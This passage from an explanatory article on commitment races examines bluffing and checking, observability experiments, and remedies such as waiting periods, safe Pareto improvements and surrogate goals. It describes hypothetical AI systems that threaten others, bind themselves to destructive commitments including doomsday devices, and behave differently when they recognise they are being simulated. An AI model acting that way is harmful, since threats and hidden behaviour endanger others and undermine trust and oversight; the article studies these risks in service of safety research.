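| 0.1 | 0 | 5% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 8 | 5% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 98 | 5% | 1% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 20% | 10% |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 10% |

The share of claims to be bound that are fake depends on the cost of checking, not the penalty. A harsher penalty deters bluffers at first, but Ben responds by checking less, which makes bluffing worthwhile again. If 100 of 1,000 drivers are really bound and 5% of claims are fake, about five of the other 900 drivers bluff.

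These results depend on several assumptions. If Ben keeps going against drivers who make no claim, honesty gets Ann −1 instead of 0, and he has to check 2/(2 + P) of claims to deter her from faking. The share of fakes stays at 5%. It rises to 50% if a check catches only one fake in ten, because Ben then has to run ten checks to catch what one would have caught before. If a check lowers his payoff by more than about 1.6 units, it is never worth running. Fakes can then make up 82% of claims before Ben does better by ignoring all claims.

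How much a check reduces the checker's payoff may also depend on how common fakes are. Suppose a check reduces it by 0.1 while fewer than 10% of claims are fake, but by 1.2 once fakes are too common for gossip to track. The share of fake claims then settles at 5% if it starts low, but rises to 60% if it starts at 20%.

Penalties also have to grow with the gain from a successful bluff. Sun and colleagues report that most real systems rely on monitoring and penalties because cryptographic proofs take so much computation. They warn that penalties work badly when a rare success brings an enormous gain, and cite a case in which attackers exploited commitments and caused a $20 million loss. If a successful bluff earned Ann 100 units instead of 1, a penalty of 8 would deter her only if Ben checked 92% of claims. A faker that can change its name may escape the penalty.

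Ben could do better by binding himself to random checks, whether or not they seem worthwhile. With a penalty of 8, checking slightly more than a tenth of claims would stop all the bluffing. For every 1,000 drivers, he would lose about 1 unit by checking and gain about 5 from the end of the bluffing. But once the bluffing stopped, he would be tempted to stop checking and keep that unit too, so drivers would want to know whether his commitment was real.

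## Are commitment races less dangerous if nobody can verify a commitment?

If Ben could prove that he will check claims at random, flexible drivers would stop bluffing. If Ann could first prove that she has no steering wheel, Ben would have to swerve. Whoever visibly commits first gets the advantage, and a commitment race begins when both try to. But if nobody can tell a real commitment from a fake one, racing may bring no advantage.

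### Why agents might race

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes the danger of commitment races for AI systems that judge every choice purely by its expected consequences. He calls such agents bullies and cowards because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and give in to credible threats themselves unless they are worried about their reputation. When two of them meet, the one that commits first can get far more than the other.

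An agent loses a commitment race if it learns of the other's commitment before making its own, regardless of which commitment was made earlier. Each agent therefore wants to commit while it still knows little about the other. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that both decide early on to punish bullies harshly. They use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one counts as bullying to the other. When they meet years later, their commitments force them into a war.

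An intelligent agent might foresee this and wait to commit. Kokotajlo replies that two agents would do better if both waited and learned more, but each gains by committing a little sooner than the other. He also thinks AI systems could make devastating commitments more easily than people can, by altering their own code. Still, he isn't certain that the problem is big.

Chicken shows how much risk a racer might accept. Suppose Ann expects Ben to throw out his steering wheel if she waits, which would leave her with −1. She then does better to throw hers out without looking if the chance that he has already thrown out his is below 18%.

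### Why hidden commitments remove the prize

A commitment that Ben can't see won't make him swerve, so Ann gains nothing by racing to make one. A reader replying to *The Commitment Races problem* points out that Ben can avoid seeing her commitment by wearing a blindfold. If both drivers wear one, neither has any reason to remove a steering wheel. But Ann has to know about Ben's blindfold before she acts, so the drivers might race to put on blindfolds instead.

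Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that, in theory, the advantage of moving first disappears if there is any chance that the second player sees the first player's move incorrectly. Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested this with a game in which a leader and then a follower each choose left or right. Payoffs are in German marks, with the leader's first.

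| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader goes right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

The follower does best by copying the leader. If she can see his choice before making her own, the leader goes left and gets 4.80. If they choose at the same time, the leader does better by going right whatever she does, so both go right and he gets 3.20.

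Now suppose the report she gets of his move is wrong 1% of the time. If she is certain that he will go left, she will dismiss any report that he went right as an error and go left anyway. But then he could go right and get 6.40, so she can't be certain that he will go left. If neither player chooses at random, the only stable outcome is for both to go right, as if she had seen nothing.

The effect on Chicken is weaker, because Chicken has two stable outcomes even when nobody moves first. A small chance of error doesn't rule out the outcome Ann prefers, but it makes the one Ben prefers possible again. If he is sure she would never throw away her wheel, he will assume he was mistaken when he saw her do it, and keep going. If she expects that, she will keep her wheel and swerve.

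van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that Bagwell's conclusion depends on ignoring outcomes in which players choose at random. In the game above, with a 1% error rate, there is also a stable outcome in which the leader goes left 99% of the time. A follower who hears "right" then can't tell whether he really went right or she has received a false report, because the two are equally likely. She goes left about half the time, which is just rarely enough that he gains nothing by going right more often. He earns almost the full 4.80. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, showed that in nearly all such games, including those with many players, at least one outcome of the error-free game approximately survives small errors.

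According to *The Fragility of Commitment*, in many standard games a commitment loses its value if the follower has to pay even a little to see it. A follower who already expects the leader to go left won't pay to check, so the leader can go right without being noticed. The commitment regains its value if the players are not perfectly rational.

### What people do with unreliable signals

Huck and Müller ran their main experiment with 120 students in Berlin, 40 for each error rate. Half were leaders, and everyone played five rounds with different partners. In the versions with errors, the leader put his choice in an envelope and drew one of 100 numbered chips, which decided whether the outside showed his true choice. Another 22 people played ten rounds with a 10% error rate.

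| Chance of a wrong signal | Leaders who went left in the first round | Leaders who went left in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 1% | 13 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| 10% | 7 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| 10%, ten rounds | 3 of 11 | 9 of 11 |

Bagwell's argument fits the first round with a 10% error rate fairly well, but not what happened as people gained experience. Followers who saw "left" on the envelope should have ignored it and gone right, but they did so only 16 times out of 212. Leaders learned that followers trusted the signal, and they took advantage of that trust.

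A few honest errors therefore seem unlikely to end a commitment race among people. But the errors in this experiment came from a random draw. If a leader could have written anything he liked on the envelope, he would have written "left" and gone right for 6.40. Followers would presumably have learned to ignore him, which would have removed the prize for committing first.

### How often would the drivers crash?

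If neither driver can show a commitment, they are back to choosing at the same time. Only one stable outcome treats them alike, and in it each goes straight with the same probability s. Swerving then earns −s on average, and going straight earns

(1 − s) − 10s = 1 − 11s.

The two are equal when s is 10%, so both drivers go straight and crash in 1% of meetings. The table compares this with other cases.

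| Situation | Ann's average payoff | Ben's average payoff | Meetings that end in a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann commits first and Ben sees it | +1 | −1 | 0% |
| Both commit before seeing what the other has done | −10 | −10 | 100% |
| Neither can show a commitment | −0.1 | −0.1 | 1% |
| Ann claims to be bound, 10% of such claims are true, and Ben ignores them all | −1.9 | −0.1 | 10% |

Verifiable commitments are safest if the drivers make them one at a time. In a close race to commit, both drivers will sometimes end up bound. If this happens in more than 1% of meetings, the drivers do worse on average than if they couldn't show commitments. Each would accept up to an 18% chance of a crash to avoid losing the race, so the rate could easily exceed 1% unless they see each other's commitments almost immediately.

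The last row shows why disbelief is dangerous. A tenth of the drivers who claim to be bound are telling the truth, and Ben crashes into all of them. The crash rate is ten times as high as when neither driver can show a commitment, because Ben now goes straight every time instead of one time in ten. He has no reason to change, since he averages −0.1 by ignoring the claims and would get −1 by yielding.

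If Ann knows that Ben will ignore her claim to be committed, she has no reason to bind herself. Crashes happen when a driver's steering has failed, when she bound herself for some reason other than influencing Ben, or when she wrongly expected him to believe her. Chicken is therefore safer without verification only if agents realise that others won't believe them and stop making real commitments.

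### What else unverifiability costs

If nobody believes a driver who really is bound, the driver has a strong reason to find a more convincing signal, such as burning goods. A race to commit can then become a contest of wasteful displays. Some displays, such as Nixon's nuclear alert, are also dangerous in themselves.

If nobody can verify a commitment, agents also can't rely on useful promises. Leskelä notes in *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* that, according to standard theories of international relations, wars are hard to avoid mainly because countries can't reliably commit to peace, even when they prefer it. Without such commitments, they also spend heavily on weapons and on watching one another.

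Suppose two countries dispute land worth 100. If they fight now, the stronger one ends up with 60 and the weaker with 20, because the war destroys the rest. The weaker country offers its rival 70 and keeps 30, which is better for both. But it is growing fast and will soon be strong enough to cut the rival's share to 40. If it can't prove that it will honour the offer, the rival does better to fight now. Checking later whether a promise was kept works in some cases, but it wouldn't help here, because by then the weaker country would be strong enough to keep the land.

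### Agents that can predict one another

Some theorists believe that agents who never meet could still bargain if each could work out how the other reasons, which they call acausal trade. For instance, two AI systems on distant planets might each do something the other wants because each predicts that the other will do the same. Kokotajlo thinks "bluffing is impossible" in this setting, where agents respond to how others actually reason and not to what they say. He concludes that agents would feel constant pressure to commit before thinking for long.

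If he is right, AI systems that can read one another well are more exposed to commitment races than people, who mostly have to guess. Faking a commitment would not work among such systems, but a real one would be highly effective.

This depends on how good the predictions are. A poor predictor might mistake a flexible agent for a bound one, and a program that recognises that it is being simulated can behave differently in the simulation. An agent can also refuse to simulate the other side, as the reader who suggested blindfolds pointed out. Kokotajlo thought the blindfold objection was weaker in this setting. A very capable agent may find it difficult to think about another agent without forming a fairly accurate idea of what it would do.

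### Threats and promises

Promises may be easier to verify than threats. Many methods of verification, like building a successor together, need the other side's help, which the target of a threat has no reason to give. Human institutions also favour promises. As Leskelä points out, a kidnapper could hardly hire a lawyer to write an enforceable contract that binds him to kill his hostages if his demands aren't met. AI systems that built a shared service for verifying commitments could also program it to reject extortion.

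If agents can verify promises but not threats, they can make peace agreements and have much less to gain by racing to threaten each other. This would be better than being able to verify all commitments or none.

However, some threats don't need the target's help. Ben can see a steering wheel fly out of a car window whether he wants to or not. Leskelä makes an exception for simple automatic devices, such as the Soviet system that could reportedly trigger a nuclear counterattack from sensor readings alone. Such devices are better suited to destructive threats than to complicated trade agreements. They are also risky for their owners, because they may respond to events nobody planned for. Unusual weather has contributed to false alarms that brought countries close to a nuclear launch.

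Refusing to look protects Ben only if it discourages Ann from committing. If she has already thrown away her steering wheel, refusing to look puts him in more danger, because he may drive on when he would otherwise have seen the wheel and swerved. Leskelä considers it unwise for an agent to bind itself to a threat that the target won't verify, but the hasty agents in Kokotajlo's race might do it anyway.

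### Slowing the race

One proposed remedy is a required waiting period. Agents would register their commitments on a shared system, such as a blockchain, and could cancel them during that period. Before it ended, each agent would submit a sealed final decision. Only the agent that registered second could make its decision depend on the other's.

Suppose Ann registers a commitment to go straight and Ben registers the same commitment one second later. Ben can submit the decision "I cancel unless Ann cancels". When the system opens the decisions, Ann hasn't cancelled, so the system cancels Ben's commitment and he swerves. To stop Ann from proving her decision early, the system lets anyone who discovers it before the deadline cancel her commitment. The scheme therefore keeps commitments unverifiable until both sides have had time to think, and enforces them afterwards.

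The argument that races are less dangerous when nobody can verify a commitment fails if agents can commit convincingly in some other way. Ann could still throw out a real steering wheel. She could also announce her decision and pay a reliable outsider to submit it for her, so that nobody who hears the announcement has the information needed to cancel the submission.

### Refusing to reward the winner

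Ben can also try to make winning the race worthless. Suppose he and Ann are dividing $10 and he thinks $5 each is fair. If she binds herself to demand $6, he accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so she averages slightly less than $5. If she demands $9, he accepts slightly less than 5/9 of the time. As long as she knows his policy, she can't gain by demanding more than $5, however early she commits.

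But this policy is itself a commitment that Ben could fake. Once Ann has demanded $6, he would rather have $4 than nothing, so a flexible Ben would announce the policy and then accept every time. The policy also goes wrong when two honest agents disagree about what is fair, as in Kokotajlo's example of the two AI systems.

Another reply to *The Commitment Races problem* quotes a 1984 story by the philosopher Derek Parfit about someone who goes further and ignores all threats. A man on an island forces his companion to work for him by threatening to set off a bomb that would kill them both. The companion makes himself always ignore threats and lets the man know it, which ends the threats. One day the man forgets and makes the same threat to get a coconut. The companion ignores him, and both die. The companion's commitment was real, but it protected him only while the other man remembered it.

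### Is the problem easy?

The April 2025 post *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argues that a superintelligent AI system would not need to rush its commitment. It only has to commit before it reads the other side's, so it can put off reading and think for as long as it likes.

Two such agents might still make slightly incompatible demands, so the post proposes limited punishment. Suppose each demands 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, and then another half a point of the other's share for every point its own share falls short of 51%. Both end up with 47%, a small loss.

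Larger disagreements are much more expensive under the same rule. If each demands d% of the pie, each ends up with

200 − 3d

per cent of it. Two demands of 55% leave each agent with 35%, two demands of 60% leave each with 20%, and two demands of two-thirds leave nothing. The rule works well only if the agents already nearly agree.

The writer found a more basic problem within days. An agent might do well to make an exception to the rule and yield to opponents that committed without knowing about the exception. Opponents couldn't exploit the exception deliberately, because knowing about it would disqualify them. But if agents generally make this exception, those that commit early, without knowing about it, win again. The writer still thought the rule might keep small disagreements from becoming disasters, but no longer thought it clearly solved the problem.

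### Making a clash less costly

DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk in April 2026, takes the problem more seriously. It describes two AI systems that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource. Each needs time to verify what the other has done, so both may lock in the demand before either finds out. An agent could promise to back down if the other has made an incompatible demand, but that would give the other a reason to demand more.

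The agenda instead recommends safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave no one worse off, whatever their original strategies. In one example, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share, while the other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. Each could keep its demand but add a clause under which they fight for control without the device if both have adopted the clause and their demands conflict. In a less destructive version, they would simulate the fight and accept the result.

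The agents have to prove that they haven't raised their demands in response to clashes becoming less harmful. Suppose Ann and Ben install brakes that reduce each driver's loss in a crash from 10 to 5. If each still goes straight 10% of the time, their average payoff improves from −0.1 to −0.05. But if the smaller loss leads each to go straight 20% of the time, they crash in 4% of meetings and the average falls to −0.2, which leaves both worse off than they were without the brakes.

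DiGiovanni acknowledges that existing proofs that agents would adopt these improvements hold only if each agent can verify exactly how the other would have responded to different commitments. If nobody can verify a commitment, agents may lose this remedy too.

Another kind of safe improvement may need less verification. An agent could build a successor with a "surrogate goal", an extra goal that draws threats away from what the agent cares about. For example, the successor might care slightly more about protecting a worthless token than about its original aims. A blackmailer would then do better to threaten the token, and nobody would lose anything important if the blackmailer carried out the threat. The other side might only have to check that the successor has this goal and is fully in charge.

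DiGiovanni expects advanced AI systems to use safe improvements by default, but doesn't consider this overwhelmingly likely, because people or early AI systems may make hasty commitments that rule out such improvements. The Center on Long-Term Risk is therefore testing whether current models recommend such commitments. According to its *Summer Update 2026*, it posted a brief first report in the first half of the year, but very limited capacity is slowing the work. Timing may matter even for agents that want to cooperate, since surrogate goals arguably work only if an agent adopts them before making any other bargaining commitments.
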